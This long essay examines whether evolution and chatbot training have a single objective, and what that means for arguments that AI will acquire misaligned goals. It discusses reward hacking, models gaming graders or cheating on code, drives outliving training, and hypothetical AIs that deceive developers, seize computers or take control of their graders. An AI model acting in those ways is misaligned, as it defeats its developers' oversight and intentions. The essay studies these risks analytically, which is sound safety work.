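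Predicting more requires working out a candidate's score before seeing whether it spreads. *Evolution of innate behavioral strategies through competitive population dynamics* makes this point about "survival of the fittest", which is nearly a tautology if the fittest are defined as those that survive. Modellers avoid the tautology by defining fitness as a function of an organism's traits. If biologists estimate from a moth's colour how many birds will find it, they can make a testable forecast of the spread of dark moths.

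*The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (Farzulla, 2026) illustrates that persistence isn't even a reliable sign of reproductive success. Suppose that 1% of all offspring turn out as type 1 and 99% as type 2, whatever their parents were. Type 2 will make up 99% of the population even if type 1 reproduces much faster, so being common doesn't show that type 2 is fitter.

Metz and Geritz set a stricter standard, under which a function counts as an optimization principle only if maximizing it gives the right end points however the available traits are restricted. The distance function for the chatbot fails this test. If its developers banned jokes, the policy would settle at 1 emoji, because people who get no jokes want 1. Minimizing the distance from the old end point would give 1.2.

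"Earn reward" partly meets the standard. If the grader is fixed, a developer can score an answer that no model has yet written and predict that training will favour it over a lower-scoring one. But if the phrase covers whatever developers decide to reward next year, no one can use it to predict anything until they decide. The phrase can also describe a goal that a model has learned, which Højmark and colleagues tested by changing what models believed about their grader.

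### What written objectives change

Natural selection also differs from every kind of training in the table in that nobody wrote its objective down. A loss function exists before training starts, and a developer can use it to compare two versions of a model without waiting to see which one prevails.

Training doesn't always follow the stated objective, though. In another of Nota and Thomas's examples, a single parameter sets the probability $p$ of choosing a certain action at each decision. With $\gamma = 0$, only the first reward counts towards the stated objective, which is $2p - 1$, so the best policy always chooses that action. The common update also gives full weight to the second decision, where the action lowers the immediate reward by twice as much as it raises it at the first. Training therefore drives $p$ to 0, and the total reward approaches −99, whereas $p = 1$ would give 99.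 The process passes the symmetry test because there is only one parameter, but the function it maximizes is $-2p$, which ranks policies in the opposite order to the stated objective.

Nota and Thomas reviewed eight algorithms in a popular software library. All the implementations left out the factor, and only one of the eight original papers acknowledged doing so. The omission has no effect if $\gamma$ is 1 or if the agent makes only one decision per episode, as when Davis and Recht treat a whole answer as one choice. Researchers could detect the mismatch only because they had a formula to compare the update with, and natural selection has no such formula to depart from.

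Developers can also hold an objective constant by freezing a reward model, a data mix or a set of opponents, so many of the failures of constancy and independence in the table are choices. Developers made those choices to get better models, so undoing them would make the objective more unitary but probably make the model worse. A species can't hold constant what it is selected for. Selective breeding is probably the biological process most like training, since a farmer can write down an index of milk yield and temperament and keep to it for decades.

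Finally, developers intend something by the formula. OpenAI could call the GPT-4o update a mistake because it had wanted something other than what the reward measured. Training can therefore fail in two ways, because the reward may not match what developers intended and the model may learn a goal that differs from the reward. Natural selection has no counterpart to the first failure, since nobody intended anything by it. The abstract of *Wright's Adaptive Landscape, Fisher's Fundamental Theorem* makes the related point that likening selection to goal-directed choice is misleading.

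An intention need not be unitary either. OpenAI's reward had to score every answer on one scale, while its release criteria used no single scale, so in that respect the reward formula was more unitary than the intentions behind it.

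## Whether the argument for misaligned goals needs a single outer objective

Neither natural selection nor the training of a modern chatbot has a single objective in the full sense. The argument that AI systems will end up with goals nobody intended is often stated as though both did, but it may not need that premise. The replies to Sotala's 2023 post are largely about whether the argument needs it.

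### What Sotala disputes

*Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* illustrates its title with a breeder who prefers light moths. Of 100 moths, 36 carry two copies of a gene variant for lightness, 48 carry one copy and 16 carry none. The breeder lets all 36 of the first group breed, three-quarters of the second and half of the third. If every chosen moth passes on 100 gametes, each original copy of the light variant leaves an average of 45 copies, and each copy of the dark variant leaves 32.5. These numbers are the variants' fitnesses, and they measure how strongly the breeder is selecting for lightness. Sotala thinks it would be odd to say that the breeder was optimizing for fitness. The equations are the same if birds do the choosing instead.

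Some biological theory supports this reading. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) examines four definitions of fitness, including inclusive fitness, and argues that each can measure how intense selection is. That would explain why biologists can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness.

The commenter who had compared selection with AlphaGo's training objected that the equations leave out the causes. A breeder picks a colour first, and that choice determines the moths' fitnesses. In the wild, the soot comes first, and dark moths become common because they survive and reproduce better. Reproduction explains the change of colour in the wild but not in the breeder's moths. This seems right to me about the causes, so "reproduction" is a better name than "dark colouring" for what selection favours, but that doesn't make the objective constant or independent of the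 population.

Sotala also denies that humans have abandoned the desires that selection gave them. People want sex, want children and want to protect children, and they weigh these desires against many others. The desire for sex was never enough for successful reproduction, because an infant dies if nobody wants to look after it. People limited their families by infanticide and neglect long before modern contraception. Foragers, for whom children are a burden, have smaller families than farmers, for whom children are an asset. On this account, people who have few children today weigh their desires in the same evolved way, but under different conditions. An AI trained only on human values might then keep to them even more reliably, since it would have no competing desires.

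A critic answered that a few sperm donors have hundreds of children, and that most other men could greatly increase their fitness with little effort by donating to sperm banks, but don't. Sotala replied that there were no sperm banks in the ancestral environment, so selection never favoured donating to them. The critic is counting descendants, while Sotala is looking at the desires that selection favoured because they led to more descendants.

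The same ambiguity affects experiments on AI. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher who largely agrees with Sotala, cites a simulated mouse that learned to reach cheese in the upper right corner of a maze. When researchers moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner. Pope considers this consistent behaviour because the mouse did what training had reinforced, though it failed by the standard of anyone who wanted it to find cheese. Another commenter wondered what could count against Sotala's description, since it seems to predict only that people selected to have two eyes will have two eyes. A trained system can hardly miss its target if the target is defined as whatever behaviour training reinforced.

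### The weak argument and the strong one

After objections in the replies, Sotala separated two arguments that the original post had not distinguished. He accepts the weak one, which is that a drive persists when its effects change. Selection favoured some human drives because they led to offspring, and people still act on those drives in situations where they don't lead to offspring. Likewise, an AI trained to do something in one context might stop doing what its developers intended in a very different context.

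The strong argument holds that selection optimized humans for one thing and that humans now pursue something almost unrecognizably different, so an AI will probably also end up pursuing something very different from what it was trained for. Sotala thinks only this argument needs selection to have had one consistent objective. Without that assumption, the claim that selection never optimized for any single thing explains modern human behaviour as well as the claim that humans broke away from their objective.

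The commenter replied that the weak argument is the whole argument. It requires only that a system has some sufficiently abstract drives, regardless of how many there are or whether the training objective changed. A drive such as breathing is practically the behaviour itself, but curiosity or fear of death doesn't specify what to do, so it can lead to entirely new actions when the facts change. For example, nobody could eradicate a disease for most of history, but people eventually eradicated smallpox out of motives that had existed all along.

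Sotala agreed that this argument didn't depend on a single objective, but pointed out that Soares and Yudkowsky had written something else. Sotala also found the smallpox example reassuring, because ancient people would have understood a story about sorcerers who destroyed a disease, and might have cheered. Sotala thought that if an AI extended its drives to new situations in that way, people would generally be happy with the result.

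That reassurance holds only if we share the drive. The commenter's example is an AI that wants to make tiny metal squiggles and pleases people only because they can switch it off. Once they can't, it stops pleasing them, although its drive hasn't changed. The weak argument shows that a drive's persistence isn't reassuring if the drive was wrong from the start, but it doesn't establish how likely training is to produce such a drive.

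There is also a simpler explanation of why humans don't aim at fitness. Another participant pointed out that a dragonfly's brain is too small to represent the idea of fitness, and that a larger brain would use too much energy. Even humans would probably have made too many mistakes if they had reasoned about fitness, so ready-made drives worked better. If that's right, humans would have acquired a mixture of drives even under a constant objective. Sotala makes the related point, in the AI's favour, that developers could train a capable system on an explicit goal from the beginning.

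### Three versions of the argument

Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* quotes Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book: "You don't get what you train for." "What you train for" could mean the reward, the behaviour that earned it or the result developers intended. The argument needs different premises for each meaning.

The missed-target argument is Sotala's strong version:

1. Selection optimized humans for one objective.
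2. Humans ended up far from that objective.
3. Developers optimize an AI for one objective by a similar process.
4. So the AI will probably end up far from its objective too.

The many-goals argument concerns what training leaves open:

1. Training rewards certain behaviour in certain situations.
2. Several goals would produce that behaviour there.
3. Those goals lead to different behaviour elsewhere.
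4. So good behaviour in training doesn't guarantee the intended goal.

The outlived-drive argument is Sotala's weak version:

1. Training strengthens a drive because of its effects in training.
2. The drive persists when conditions change.
3. Under the new conditions it has different effects.
4. So the system may do things that its training would have discouraged.

They depend on the five tests to very different degrees:

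| Argument | What it needs from the outer objective | If training fails the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Missed target | All five | There may be no agreed target to miss |
| Many goals | None | More behaviour to fit, but often still several goals that fit it |
| Outlived drive | A reward that stays constant long enough to instil a drive | A drive can outlive its conditions during training |

The missed-target argument needs a single definition of the target and a single measure of how far the system is from it. The target must also stay constant and not depend on the system, or it could move as the system approaches it. Suppose training rewards short answers for 900 steps and thorough ones for the last 100, and the model still gives short answers. It has missed its latest objective but met the one that applied for 90% of its training. The argument also needs a single selection process, because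 developers may want to keep a model that scores poorly on the training loss.

The argument that many different goals fit the same training behavior does not require a single outer objective. In an online discussion of the evolution analogy, one participant explained that training never imposes the constraint "pursue X", only constraints of the form "in these situations, behave like this". A model rewarded for truthful answers to questions its graders can check might be truthful in general, or only when someone can check.

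Training an agent on several objectives can rule out simple goals without settling which complicated goal it has. The agent from *Risks from Learned Optimization* might be seeking doors or red things. If developers add mazes with blue doors and reward only doors, they eliminate the goal of reaching red things. If they also add mazes that reward red objects, with a sign at the entrance to tell the two kinds apart, neither simple goal fits. "Doors under this sign, red objects under that one" fits, and so does "whatever this maze's scoring rule rewards". With an unfamiliar sign at the entrance, the first goal gives no guidance, while an agent with the second would try to work out the new rule.

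One argument for misaligned goals is that a drive can outlive the objective that rewarded it. When the objective changes during training, developers can observe this problem early. Claude Mythos Preview wrote notes to a reviewer on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, because other environments had rewarded the habit. The small models that learned to trust hints kept following them when the hints were wrong. Later training can also penalize an outdated drive, and Anthropic's developers arranged such a penalty within days. Natural selection may be acting against the desire for few children in the same way, but over many generations.

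### What a plural objective does to the comparison

Sotala's optimism relied on contrasting a changeable selection process with an AI trained on one thing. The contrast holds for a picture classifier. But a chatbot rewarded for correctness, user approval and brevity is more like the humans in Sotala's account, who were selected for a mixture of competing desires. By Sotala's reasoning, such a chatbot should be less reliable than an AI trained only on human values.

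Restoring the similarity between training and natural selection doesn't help the missed-target argument much, though. If humans had no single target, they aren't an example of a system that missed one. And if a chatbot rewarded for both honesty and approval chooses approval in some new situation, it is still following its rewards, but weighing them in a way its developers may dislike.

We can still look at one trait at a time. A sceptic in the same discussion of the analogy considered violence. On high estimates, the average human ancestor may have killed about 0.25 people, so evolution presumably selected against random violence but sometimes favoured killing. Most people now have a strong aversion to murder, but it varies between people, gives way to strong enough incentives, and seems weaker for methods unlike the ancestral ones, such as drone strikes. The sceptic gave this record a B-minus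 as evidence about training an AI not to kill. The other participant thought even that was too generous, because the AI's situation would differ so much from our ancestors'.

The sceptic also denied that humans' caring about things other than their genes is by itself evidence of danger. If people had cared only about maximizing their genetic fitness, the sceptic would have been more worried about AI. The reply was that the many-goals argument already gives the reason for concern, and that evolution mainly helps to explain it. I think this is the right way to use the example, because it can show that selecting for an effect may produce a drive towards something else, but we can't estimate how often AI training would fail from one species.

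### Whether humans are a failure at all

Soares separates the claim that humans don't maximize fitness from the more contentious claim that an AI that valued goodness only as humans value fitness would produce a bad future. The first claim is hard to deny. Soares asks whether you would agree to be killed and replaced by something that used your atoms to spread your genes as effectively as possible, and he doubts that parents would stop loving their children if the children gave up their genomes.

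The second claim requires more than the first. Soares argues that small differences in values become large when a powerful system pushes its aims to extremes. He dismisses as wishful thinking the reply that an AI might learn niceness from having to live among other intelligent agents, as humans did. But the human example is inconclusive. It shows partial success as well as partial failure, since people do care about their children, and how much damage a partial failure does depends on the AI's power and on what constrains it.

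Jacob Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) draws the opposite conclusion from the same example, humans. Measured by copies of their genes, humans are by Cannell's estimate more than 10,000 times as successful as a typical great ape species. Cannell adds that if intelligence usually made a species lose interest in reproducing, we might expect to find the ruins of other intelligent species that had died out, and we don't. Cannell thinks Soares is criticizing a design detail, that people don't consciously pursue fitness, when all that matters is how much fitness they achieve.

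The best reply in the discussion was that selection favours genes that increase their share of the population, not their number of copies. Suppose a gene gives its carriers 5% more offspring than their neighbours but lowers everyone's reproduction by 10% once everybody carries it, with proportionally smaller losses before then. It will spread to the whole population. If that population had exactly replaced itself before, each generation will now be $1.05 \times 0.9 = 0.945$ times the size of the last. The gene's share will stay at 100% while its number of copies falls, and the species may go extinct.

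Cannell answered that humans are a success by any reasonable measure, so the choice of measure doesn't matter. They clearly are a success by population or total body mass, but most people increase their genes' share of the next generation by far less than they could. The disagreement persists because natural selection has no absolute score that could settle it.

Katja Grace's *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* (2024) also argues that humans are surprisingly well aligned with selection. A reader replied that this supports the prediction that AI will eventually be very good at surviving, not that it will do what people trained it to do. This is a serious problem for using human success as reassurance, because an AI could replicate very successfully without being the helpful assistant its developer wanted.

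Cannell's optimism also depends on his expectation that there will be many AI systems with differing values, whose errors would average out. In a later exchange, he compared a single AI suddenly taking over to one medieval person gaining control of the world by magic, and gave a 50–90% chance that the resulting world would still score reasonably well on fitness.

Averaging works only if the errors are independent. If each of $N$ agents has an error with variance 1, and any two errors have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average is

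$$\frac{1}{N} + \left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)\rho$$

For 100 agents, this is 0.01 with no correlation but about 0.5 with a correlation of 0.5. A hundred copies of one model would have a correlation near 1, and models trained on similar text and rewards might have one almost as high.

### Intention as the yardstick

Developers want a particular result from training, so they have a measure of failure that selection lacks. Steven Byrnes's *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* illustrates this by replacing evolution with a fictional designer called Ev. About 100,000 years ago, Ev wants humans who each come close to maximizing their own inclusive fitness, given how the rest of the species behaves. She designs a brain that learns and gives it innate rewards, such as pleasure in sweet food and an aversion to pain. She tests the design in Africa, adjusts it, and leaves.

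When Ev returns in 2025, people still like sweet food, as Sotala would point out. But they have also invented ice cream, and they take drugs to suppress the appetite she gave them and explore imaginary landscapes indoors. Byrnes argues that this would surprise Ev, and that an AI that can invent new options for itself may surprise its developers just as much.

In the story, Ev has a single intention but installs several rewards. In that respect she resembles a chatbot's developers more than natural selection does. She can be surprised by the result however many rewards she installs, because she can compare it with what she wanted. Developers can also compare a model with what they wanted, without treating the loss as the standard, as OpenAI did with its GPT-4o update.

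Developers' intentions are rarely unitary either, but they can still be enough to rule out some models. Suppose developers score three models on helpfulness, honesty and safety, and the results are (8, 5, 6), (5, 8, 6) and (2, 1, 1). To choose between the first two, they have to weigh helpfulness against honesty. They can reject the third without weighing anything, because it is worse on every criterion. An AI that deceived its developers and seized their computers would presumably also be worse on every criterion, so they would reject it whatever weights they chose. The argument for catastrophic misalignment therefore requires much less agreement about the target than an argument about exactly how polite a chatbot should be.

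Intention does fail to settle cases that nobody has considered. Byrnes imagines that humans replace their DNA with a different, cancer-proof molecule. Ev might be indifferent or appalled, and nothing in her design shows which. Developers, unlike Ev, can tell us what they want in such a case, but their answer may depend on what has happened to them in the meantime, including what their AI systems have told them.

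One objection to the analogy is that Ev was careless, whereas modern developers can test a model in many environments, inspect its internal activity and supervise it while it works. Byrnes agrees that supervision makes a big difference, since Ev was away for 100,000 years. He is less confident in testing before release, because a system that keeps discovering things will face situations that the tests didn't include.

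### What evolution corresponds to

Byrnes's story also changes which process stands for AI training. In the usual analogy, evolution is the training run. Byrnes instead compares the genome to the code that developers write, and a human lifetime of learning to the training run. Others match evolution to the whole field of machine-learning research, which tries out designs and keeps the ones that work. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, prefers animal breeding, where somebody chooses on purpose:

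| Comparison | Counterpart of the training run | Human or animal evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Soares and Yudkowsky | Evolution | Whether humans pursue fitness |
| Byrnes, and those who match evolution to the field | Learning within one lifetime | Whether adults pursue their innate rewards |
| Christiano | Selective breeding | Whether bred animals keep the traits people chose |

If a lifetime is the training run, people's failure to pursue fitness looks less surprising. A genome can't specify an abstract goal in a newborn brain, so it supplies rewards such as sweetness, and the brain learns the rest from experience. Pope also concludes that modern people each learn afresh from modern experience, rather than being trained in the ancestral environment and then moved to a new one. On this view, a forager and an office worker are two training runs with different data.

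This comparison doesn't provide a single objective, because innate rewards include food, warmth and company, and the research field is no more unified than the companies in it. But it does offer billions of training runs instead of one, with mixed results. Many people avoid cocaine because they expect it to be rewarding and don't want to become addicts, so they aren't simply pursuing their innate rewards. Byrnes nevertheless thinks cultures tend to drift towards things that trigger those rewards more directly, such as ice cream, social media and fentanyl.

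People who accept the comparison disagree about whether it is reassuring. In one discussion, a participant distinguished the gap between what a system values and what its rewards favour from the gap between what it values and what its designers wanted. The participant argued that humans show both gaps, so AI systems may too. An opponent expected the second gap to be much smaller for AI because developers give far denser feedback. The first participant estimated that fitness takes about 50 years to register, the time it takes to have grandchildren, and that a big training run takes about five months, a factor of only 120. The opponent replied that selection usually takes thousands of years to produce a noticeable trait in a mammal, and that 10,000 years would make the factor 24,000.

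Evolution also can't correct a person's rewards halfway through life, whereas Anthropic changed its training environments partway through a run. This favours Christiano's comparison to selective breeding. He thinks humans bred for friendliness and openness to correction would quite likely have those traits across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest friendly humans ran the programme, he expects it would work until abilities far exceeded today's, and then plausibly break down. His conclusion is much more tentative than the one usually drawn from evolution, and it doesn't require the breeder to have a single aim.

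### Pope on the sudden break

Soares predicted a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas but its good behaviour doesn't. Pope argues that human history is no evidence for this. If a brain makes two learning updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, while selection adjusts the genes once. In other animals, nearly everything an individual has learned is lost when it dies. Humans pass some of it on through culture, and if only one part in 10,000 lasts, culture still accumulates information about 100,000 times as fast as genes do. AI developers don't discard learning on that scale, so AI has no comparable sudden gain to make from retaining it.

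*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* observes that Pope thinks the human case supports no side, including his own, because its cause is known. In the discussion of the response, Pope put the point in terms of probability. If a sudden break was nearly certain given general features of optimization and nearly impossible without them, the human break would be strong evidence for those features. Starting from even odds, if a break had a 1% chance without those features, seeing one raises their probability to 99%. But if culture alone would have made the break 90% likely, their probability rises only to 53%.

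Byrnes replies that humans don't only pass on ideas, but also judge which ones make sense and build new ideas on those. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month will learn more mathematics without any new data. Byrnes expects an AI that can do all of this in every field to transform its own circumstances, as humans did, and to keep doing so.

Pope makes a strong case against using human history to predict how quickly AI will improve, though he accepts that AI could speed up through other routes, such as doing AI research. His case is weaker against the arguments about goals. Gradual progress would give developers more time to notice a drive that persists after the conditions that made it useful have gone, but it would not reduce the number of goals that fit the same training record. Neither side of this dispute depends on the training objective being unitary.

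### Reward as a target, and the risks of one motive or many

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, rejects the assumption behind much of this debate that a system trained on reward will aim at reward. In his account, reward strengthens whatever thoughts led to it. Someone who enjoys a pizza with friends becomes more likely to think "the shop is nearby" on a similar evening, but needn't come to value the pleasure signal in their brain. An agent rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin was probably representing rubbish and bins when it earned the reward, so training strengthens its tendency to deal with rubbish.

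Pope states the parallel with Sotala directly, calling reward a measure of update strength and not the selection target. In the simplest reinforcement-learning algorithm, the update after an answer $y$ with reward $R$ is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,R\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$$

so doubling the reward has the same effect as doubling the step size. That is true of each update, but the average over updates has a direction of its own. Suppose a model chooses between answers A and B with equal probability, and its parameter is the logarithm of the odds of A. The slope of the log-probability is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. If A earns 1 and B earns 0.2, the average push is

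$$0.5 \times 1 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.2 \times (-0.5) = 0.2$$

which is also the slope of the average reward. Reward can be a multiplier in every step and still be what the process climbs. Turner's claim about the trained model is separate, and this calculation leaves it open.

The main objection to Turner is that gradient descent should, over time, favour a policy that aims at reward, because it does better whenever completing the task and earning reward require different actions. Turner answers that training can create new ways of thinking but builds more easily on those a system already uses, and that an early agent has no more reason to think about reward than about the colour of the walls. In 2025 he added that he hadn't realized how pretraining on text would make thoughts about reward available from the start. The later o3 checkpoints responded more to their supposed grader, which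 suggests that this qualification matters.

*Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* retains the narrower claim that current reinforcement learning does not necessarily produce a system that acts to maximize its reward function. That claim is compatible with the results for both o3 and Olmo 3. The title also refers to a pressure outside the model, since researchers will probably change a training method if it produces agents that earn little reward.

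Turner also allows in his essay that a broad range of tasks might favour thoughts about reward over narrower habits, but he adds that broad training selects just as strongly for agents that just do the rewarded activities. So training on many tasks could produce either many narrow drives or one general motive, as the experiments on o3 and on models that cheat only while programming also suggest.

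The two outcomes call for different precautions. If a model has many narrow drives, developers have to test each kind of work separately, and they may be unable to predict which drive will determine the model's behavior in an unfamiliar situation. But a fault in one drive may affect only one area.

A general reward-seeker would be easier to predict while its graders were accurate and it believed they were watching. But its good behaviour on supervised tasks would be weak evidence of how it would behave unsupervised, and it would have a reason to deceive or take control of whatever graded it. It would also be a strange case for the missed-target argument, because it would pursue exactly what its training rewarded and still not be what its developers wanted.
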